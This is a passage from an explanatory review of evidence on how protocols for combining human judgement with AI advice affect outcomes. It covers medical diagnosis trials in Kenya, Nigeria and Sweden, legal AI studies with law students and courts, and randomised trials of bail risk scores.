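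A simpler explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, against 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 when counting only the first choice on its list. When the researchers limited the analysis to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. That analysis leaves out many cases where the advice could matter, and a separate analysis adjusting for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. The format may therefore help people think, but part of its benefit comes from better advice.

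The list's poor results are still a warning to designers, because a ranked list looks like the natural format for doctors, who routinely consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list look complete, as in the fault-tree experiments, and discourages doctors from thinking of others.

### Steps that make people think

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With AI, the usual methods are to delay the advice or to make people commit to their own answer first, as in Everett's AI-second workflow.

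*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing steps with AI advice and found that they reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simply explaining the recommendations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses designs by asking users what they like could easily discard its safest one. The benefit also went mostly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

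Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants, especially those with a low need for cognition. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

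Timing may matter more than the amount of friction. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 doctors in China diagnose ten written cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. The researchers varied only what the doctors read about who was responsible for the result.

| What doctors were told | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
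| No rule about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder about responsibility appears when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points with the same model and cases. If that result holds up, it strongly supports the weak claim. Equal responsibility seemed to lower accuracy, though that difference could have been due to chance. Equal responsibility also made doctors' confidence match their results much less closely.

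The trial had 24 doctors in each group, so it needs repeating. The 22-point gap in final accuracy between the equal-responsibility and reminder groups is also hard to explain. Both groups started with similar accuracy, received advice from the same model, and changed their diagnoses about equally often, which was more often than the group with no rule. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made doctors less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt.

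A more radical design omits the AI's recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain to look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. Some got recommendations, with or without extra explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but got no recommendation. A control group had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups.

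Their mistakes did differ. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes people accept, *F* the share of false themes they accept, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Ability is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A lower *c* means people say yes on less evidence.

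Suppose, with invented numbers, that one doctor spots 80% of brain bleeds and wrongly suspects a bleed in 20% of other patients. Another spots 90% and wrongly suspects a bleed in 34%. Both have a *d′* of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling patients with bleeds from those without. But *c* is 0 for the first doctor and about −0.43 for the second, who misses half as many bleeds and raises more false alarms.

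Recommendations lowered people's threshold for answering yes by 0.19 to 0.34. People who only explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as those without AI. Benk and Miller regard the shift as a hidden bias. People who knew more about the task were just as prone to it. But the starting threshold was a cautious 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards the middle. A lower threshold could well be safer for a suspected bleed. It would be worse in the forensic work that Benk and Miller have in mind, where a false yes means accusing an innocent person.

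People without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation, and they were no more accurate overall. A busy clinic is unlikely to accept the extra time for every case.

Liu and Wu's reminder takes less effort because it appears only when the doctor and the AI disagree, and doctors who received it reported a lower mental load than those with no rule. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may start to ignore such reminders over time, which is also a risk with mandatory alerts in live clinics. The reminder also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which will happen more often if the model is given the doctor's diagnosis before it produces its own.

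## What happened when AI checks were built into the care of real patients?

Doctors in a study of written cases usually read the AI's advice because reading it is part of the task, but clinicians with a full waiting room can ignore it. Penda Health, the chain of clinics in Kenya, has worked on this problem for years, and two large studies have measured the results.

### From reminders to a background check

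Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built its tools.

In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its electronic patient record to give reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was doing other quality work at the same time, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reminders, but no AI model contributed to it. The trees were narrow in scope, and the officers still made many errors in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

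Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button during the visit, chose what to get feedback on, and read the reply. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated the feedback good or outstanding in 85 of them, and found nothing unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often left correct feedback unused. A clinician who is wrongly confident also has little reason to request a check.

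The second version, from January 2025, runs without the clinician having to request it. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

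Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. At first it ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each part of the record gives the warning sooner, but in testing it could set off repeated alerts. If a red alert appeared while the clinician was typing in the next box, acknowledging it triggered a check of the unfinished text, which could produce another red alert.

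Clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, so the threshold for each colour matters a great deal. Penda sets the thresholds in the prompt, with examples of what should be red, yellow or green. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, are red because they are so important for choosing tests and making a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

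Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because it was quick and learned well from examples in the prompt. Some stronger models had not come out yet. Penda also considered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but decided that a fast reply mattered more than their advantage on difficult questions, since clinicians can't act on a warning that arrives after the decision. Even GPT-4o became slow when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework the software to get the average response under three seconds. A service that reviewed records overnight could sensibly have picked the slower, stronger model, so in this case the protocol partly determined which model was best.

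### The same model with and without active support

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared visits to the 57 clinicians who had it with visits to the 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

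For the first month, clinicians had some initial training but no follow-up. The model ran silently for the group without the tool, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so having the tool made little difference to what clinicians did.

Penda judged the alerts mostly sound, so in March it began actively supporting their use. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also saw how their share of unresolved red alerts ranked against their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

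| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. In the later period, the diagnostic error rate was roughly 35% without the tool and 29% with it, and the treatment error rate was roughly 57% without it and 49% with it.

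Comparing the two columns is the closest thing in live care to a test of deployment with the model held constant. The effect on treatment errors tripled and the effect on diagnostic errors more than doubled, which supports the weak claim that the protocol matters. The cause is less certain, because Penda also spent the first month rewriting prompts, adjusting thresholds and fixing slow responses, while clinicians were getting used to the tool. Most of these were protocol changes other than coaching. Korom and colleagues describe the later effect as significantly greater, but a rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that chance could explain both increases.

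The fall in unresolved red alerts is firmer evidence because the other group provides a comparison over the same weeks. It is still imperfect, because clinicians knew that Penda was ranking them on this number and could clear some alerts just by writing more in the record. But the alerts did track real problems. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 20.5% of those that ended with a green tick.

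Two deaths during the study show how much can depend on whether a model's advice reaches the clinician. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who didn't have the tool. The model, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have the tool, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The model had recommended oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. Penda's reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. In either case, a more capable model could have helped only if its advice had reached the clinician.

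The tool made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Clinicians may also have learned from using it. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among those who had the tool and didn't fall among those without it.

There are reasons for some caution about the headline figures. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. When two of these physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for these calls.

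### Better records, similar outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of the effect on patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, still running on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

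The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group it came from. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

The adjusted result is the reverse, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group. The results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If some clinics have more failures than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate about 5 fewer failures per 1,000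 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. So the tool may have helped a little, but the result was not statistically significant, and a large benefit is unlikely.

Reviewers rated the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Most measures of particular decisions showed no such difference. Officers in the two groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to give malaria drugs without a positive test, and to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost.

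Better records did not lead to clearly fewer failures, in large part because failures were rare. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. If failures had instead fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped from 2% to about 1.7%, which this trial could not have distinguished from no effect. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

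Many of the illnesses would also have got better anyway. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure without AI. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold counts as an error, but the patient recovers. Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, take longer than 14 days to do harm. Patients may even prefer some errors. In the earlier study, 7.9% of those who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

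Reviewers judged the model's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 cases with red alerts. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the reviewers thought 71.6% of those choices were unjustified. The trial offered no extra incentives to use AI Consult, so it tested the tool without part of the programme that had accompanied it in March, much as a hospital might adopt the five headings of I-PASS without the training.

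The control group may also have given unusually good care. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less for AI Consult to improve. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some control officers had probably used AI Consult for weeks and learned from it. To measure how much coaching helps, a trial could randomise officers to the tool with coaching, the tool without coaching, or no tool. Neither Penda study compared AI Consult with the same tool on a stronger model, so they can't show whether coaching or a stronger model would do more.

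### When the judge has met the patient

Both Penda studies measured the quality of care mainly from written records, and an LLM that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study in Kano, Nigeria, that could distinguish better care from better notes.

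At two clinics, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then read feedback from an LLM and revised the plan if they wished. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so nobody was treated on the basis of the LLM's advice. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one involved AI. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

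The health workers said the feedback had helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed what they would prescribe for 54% of patients. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were less than one percentage point better, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

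Academic doctors who read only the written records reached a different conclusion. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the on-site physicians' ratings of harm were high or had changed a lot. The share of plans in which the academic doctors found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a difference of under 4 points, again within the range of chance.

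It isn't obvious who was right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM tended to recommend more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, but the physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work. The laboratory results are less open to dispute, and they were discouraging. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 for urinary infection, which also found one. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Dropping the positive test was a human error, because the LLM's feedback was to make sure the test was positive before treating.

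The result also matters for the most common handoff rule in medical AI, which is that a clinician makes the final decision. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and about 34% of those that would move it further away. Their judgement did little to separate good advice from bad, much as users in the Oxford trial did barely better than picking at random from a chatbot's suggestions.

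Part of the trouble was that the LLM had only the health worker's notes. When the researchers gave it the physician's account of the symptoms instead, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

Penda's gains could still be real despite these findings. The Kano tool gave an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, without colours like Penda's to separate serious recommendations from optional ones, and the health workers had no real treatment decision to make. But the comparison gives a reason to discount ratings based on records alone. Penda could check its results the same way, by having a second clinician see a sample of patients.

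### An AI score that decides who needs a second reader

In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI model to decide which scans needed both. The model, which reads images and is not an LLM, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, marks where the model suspected cancer.

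*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
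| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because they include cancers that the readers missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a trial in which AI-supported reading led to 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference small enough that chance could easily have produced it. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

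Sensitivity did rise, but the trial doesn't show how many lives the earlier detection will save. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the handoff rule from that of the model. Scans in the AI group went to a different number of readers, and those readers had scores and marks from the model. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers while the rule saved the time, but the trial had no group with the marks and two readers for every scan, or with the rule and no marks. The rule also depends on a good model, because an unreliable score would leave more cancers among the scans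 that only one radiologist reads. A better model might let a clinic send even fewer scans to a second reader, which would make the protocol more valuable.

A different Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, comes closer to isolating the effect of the rule. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the study compared several ways of combining radiologists with the same AI. Two radiologists without AI detected 250 cancers, AI alone detected 246, one radiologist plus AI detected 261, and two radiologists plus AI detected 269. Adding two radiologists to the same AI therefore raised the count by 23 cancers, or about 9%. More readers will usually find more cancers, though, and each extra reader takes time and may recall more healthy women. One radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, with fewer false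 alarms.

Under MASAI's rule, a radiologist still looked at every scan, a safeguard that a company might be tempted to drop. A low score removed only the second reader, so the trial is no evidence for letting AI clear low-risk scans alone. As an expert points out in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of scanner, and radiologists of moderate to high experience. A less experienced reader working alone might miss more.

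### When AI takes the history and a doctor decides

Google's AMIE follows a simpler handoff rule, with every case going to a doctor. In the Boston study, from April to November 2025, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The Lancet has since published the work, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

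AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from both the patient and the doctor. Brodeur and colleagues asked three independent clinicians to compare these plans with the doctors' own, without knowing which was which. The clinicians found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This somewhat supports leaving the decision to the doctor, who had examined the patient and knew what the clinic could offer. However, the sample was too small to rule out a difference in safety.

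The evaluators also rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses as similar in quality, but the two sets were not independent. The doctors had AMIE's list available before they saw the patient, so some of the agreement may be due to anchoring. The same problem affects the finding that AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and the doctors writing in that chart may have read AMIE's suggestions.

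As a second safeguard, the supervising physician talked to the patient after every chat, before the case reached the doctor, and corrected any mistakes by the AI. A clinic that adopted AMIE to save doctors' time would probably drop this step, and patients could then spend up to five days with an uncorrected error before their appointment. To find out how much the supervisor contributed, a trial would have to randomise patients to AMIE with or without the conversation afterwards, and have some way of catching serious errors in both groups.

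## What does the evidence from law show?

One legal trial compared a stronger model with a more structured system, which neither Penda study did. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave law students o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval. A retrieval system searches a database, such as a library of cases and statutes, for passages relevant to the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, ideally with links to them.

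### A stronger model or a legal database?

The 127 students came from two American law schools. Their six assignments resembled a new lawyer's work: an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases, and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI, and the graders didn't know which assignments were done with which tool or without AI. The percentages below come from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

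| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, in the four assignments where each tool clearly helped | n/a | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six assignments | n/a | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Invented facts or sources, in all the work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

The stronger model improved quality more than Vincent did, and it deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Vincent mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent made it less accurate in one assignment.

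Vincent's advantage on invented material could be due to chance. Each condition covered about 254 pieces of work. By a rough calculation, if both tools invented material at the same rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about one time in 17.

The two tools differed in more than structure. Vincent had a legal database, offered ready-made prompts suited to the task and the uploaded documents, and ran on a different model without o1-preview's extended reasoning. Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it counts here as part of the protocol, but it changes what the model reads more than how the student works with the model. The trial tested only two of the four combinations in the two-by-two design, a weaker model with structure and a stronger model in open chat. No group used o1-preview with retrieval, and no group used Vincent's model on its own.

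Schwarcz and colleagues think that combining the two could bring more benefit than the sum of their separate effects, but their trial could not test this. They were more doubtful about ready-made prompts, because models are getting better at working out what a user needs.

An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Those students and the ones with o1-preview both worked in open chat, so the larger gain in quality with o1-preview is probably due in part to the better model. Comparing two separate trials is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of the two models.

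### How often do legal tools invent the law?

According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters advertised that their retrieval-based legal tools would "avoid" hallucinations or provide "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues tested these tools and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of challenging queries, as reported in Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*. Clio, which now sells the legal AI tool Vincent, also cites an earlier Stanford study in which general models gave such answers to 58% to 88% of specific questions about federal court cases.

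Those two ranges come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) covers two kinds of error, citing cases that don't exist and mischaracterising real ones. Retrieval should help most with nonexistent cases. A lawyer who clicks a link and finds a real judgment may not read far enough to notice that it doesn't support the argument.

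The Stanford figures describe products from 2024, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent rate for the versions now on sale. Models have improved on more general tests. Clio cites a benchmark on which 22% of responses from OpenAI's o3 contained a major factual error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. That is a large gain from a model upgrade, but the benchmark didn't test legal research, so its results can't replace an updated rate for legal products.

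### Telling lawyers to check

Lawyers were already responsible for what they file, and some courts also require them to verify AI-assisted filings or certify that they have done so. False citations have continued. Clio reports that by July 2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,700 court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. Sanctions for misusing AI reached a record $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, with one Oregon lawyer accounting for $109,700.

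The count can't show whether the rules work. More lawyers use AI each year, judges and opponents have become better at spotting fake cases, and a decision may come months after the filing, so the number could rise even if each rule made lawyers more careful. A better test would be to look up every citation in a random sample of filings from courts that had adopted a certification rule and from similar courts that had not yet done so. This would also find false citations that nobody had noticed.

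There are good reasons to doubt that a signature is enough. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths, and a lawyer can likewise sign a certificate without checking the work. Schwarcz writes in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly. Lawyers facing a deadline have the least time for this checking, even though they have the most reason to use AI.

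Lawyers can also check citations in the wrong place. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* warns that Google's AI summaries sometimes describe a nonexistent case from its citation alone. This has happened even when the search results included a court order reprimanding a lawyer for citing that case. A rule that requires lawyers to verify citations without specifying where leaves room for this mistake. Filing software could look up each citation in an official database and reject any it can't find. That would stop invented cases, whichever model wrote the brief, but not misleading descriptions of real ones.

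### Building the check into the work

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for the Los Angeles trial court. It deals with debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the debt collector by default. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases there, so court staff may be the only people who would notice a flaw. They have about four minutes per case, and the average file is 55 pages long.

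The system, called the Default Assistant, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and checks the legal requirements one at a time. It finds relevant pages and has the model extract quotes and tables from them. Ordinary software then searches for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with links to the evidence. The check should remove invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real passage.

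The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the AI assistant. Students with it were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Students without AI caught a defect that should have blocked the judgment entirely, such as a debt too old to sue over, in eight of eleven reviews, and students with it did so in nine. The difference was larger when the collector had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed. Students without AI caught this in 11 of 18 reviews, and students with it did so in 17.

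Both groups worked through a checklist, which is not standard in the court, and had up to ten minutes per case. The checklist, the training and the extra time may have mattered more than the AI. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to block judgment. But the unaided students also rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect, so they caught more defects partly because they rejected more cases overall. Students using the assistant rejected 9% of the cases without such a defect.

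Students with the assistant still showed some automation bias, accepting wrong recommendations on some points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the GPT-4 trials with doctors, by contrast, the model alone scored higher than the people using it. The students may have been able to improve on the AI's answers because checking a date against a highlighted line is much easier than judging a diagnosis.

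The form of AI help matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work.

### When to bring in the AI

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota varied when students could use AI. About 100 law students first wrote a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. One group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other had no AI. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a new client's problem, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

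Students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first memo, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and they also wrote better second memos after losing access to it. The law school suggests that early use strengthened their independent reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that they had better notes. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used Gemini had a better memo to work from. The multiple-choice test avoided this problem because students took it without notes. It showed no sign that AI had harmed their understanding, but its six questions were too few to detect a small difference.

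Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weak memos tended to improve in the revision stage and strong ones to get worse. Some of this would happen without AI. A memo that scores unusually well has often had some luck with the grader and is likely to score lower next time, while an unusually bad memo is likely to score higher. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change Gemini caused.

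The University of Minnesota Law School concludes that how people use AI matters more than which tool they have. This is very close to the comparative claim, but the trial can't support it because every student who used AI used the same model. The results do support the weak claim, since that model helped at one stage and appeared to harm some work at another.

### Risk scores in real bail hearings

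Much of the evidence on LLMs in law comes from students doing set exercises, mostly drafting, where no client could lose a case because of a mistake. The strongest evidence about people's actual lives comes from an older decision aid, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a fixed formula to turn a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history into scores for the risk of missing a court date or being arrested again. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation to the judge.

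In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised bail hearings between 2017 and 2019 so that the court official saw the PSA in about half of them. The official chose between a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying, and cash bail. It is hard to judge whether these choices were right because, if the official sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

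Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation gets around it. Call a decision wrong if the official releases someone who then offends, or sets bail for someone who would not have offended if released. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about the same share of each would offend if released. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the official released someone who offended, and *B* the share in which the official released someone who didn't. When officials see the score, the change in the error rate is

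Δerror = (*A* with score − *A* without) − (*B* with score − *B* without).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing the score in 1,000 hearings leads to 20 more releases, raising *A* by 5 cases and *B* by 15. That means 5 more wrongful releases but 15 fewer needless bail orders, so errors fall by 10. The researchers can calculate this without knowing which individuals would have offended.

The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Officials who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendation more often, with agreement rising from about 70% to 76%, but the error rate did not detectably change. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more needless bail, and so would following Llama 3, which the researchers gave the facts behind the score and asked to decide. The Llama 3 result is weak evidence about current models, since Llama 3 is old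 and received only a short list of facts.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results, which were similar. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, officials gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested for a new offence, and the PSA made no detectable difference to missed court dates or days in jail.

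Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, which is a fault in the model. Second, bail itself seemed to have little effect on what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with low cash bail. If that is right, neither a better score nor a better way of presenting it could have changed much.

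A second trial, in Utah, covered 9,855 first arrests. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report figures that allow a comparison.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score shown | Utah, no score | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

In both places, showing officials the score raised their agreement with the PSA by about six points. In Utah this meant more releases, because judges' decisions had been much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the officials' decisions, and releases hardly changed. The same tool can therefore make a court more lenient or leave it about as strict as before, depending on the judges who use it.

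A rough calculation from the Utah tables puts the rate of new arrests within two years at about 17% with the score and 16% without, a difference well within chance. More people were released without detectably more crime, but Imai and colleagues caution that whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of needless bail against the harm of a crime that bail might have prevented. They also argue that a useful score should estimate how bail would change a person's behaviour, rather than only how risky that person is if released.

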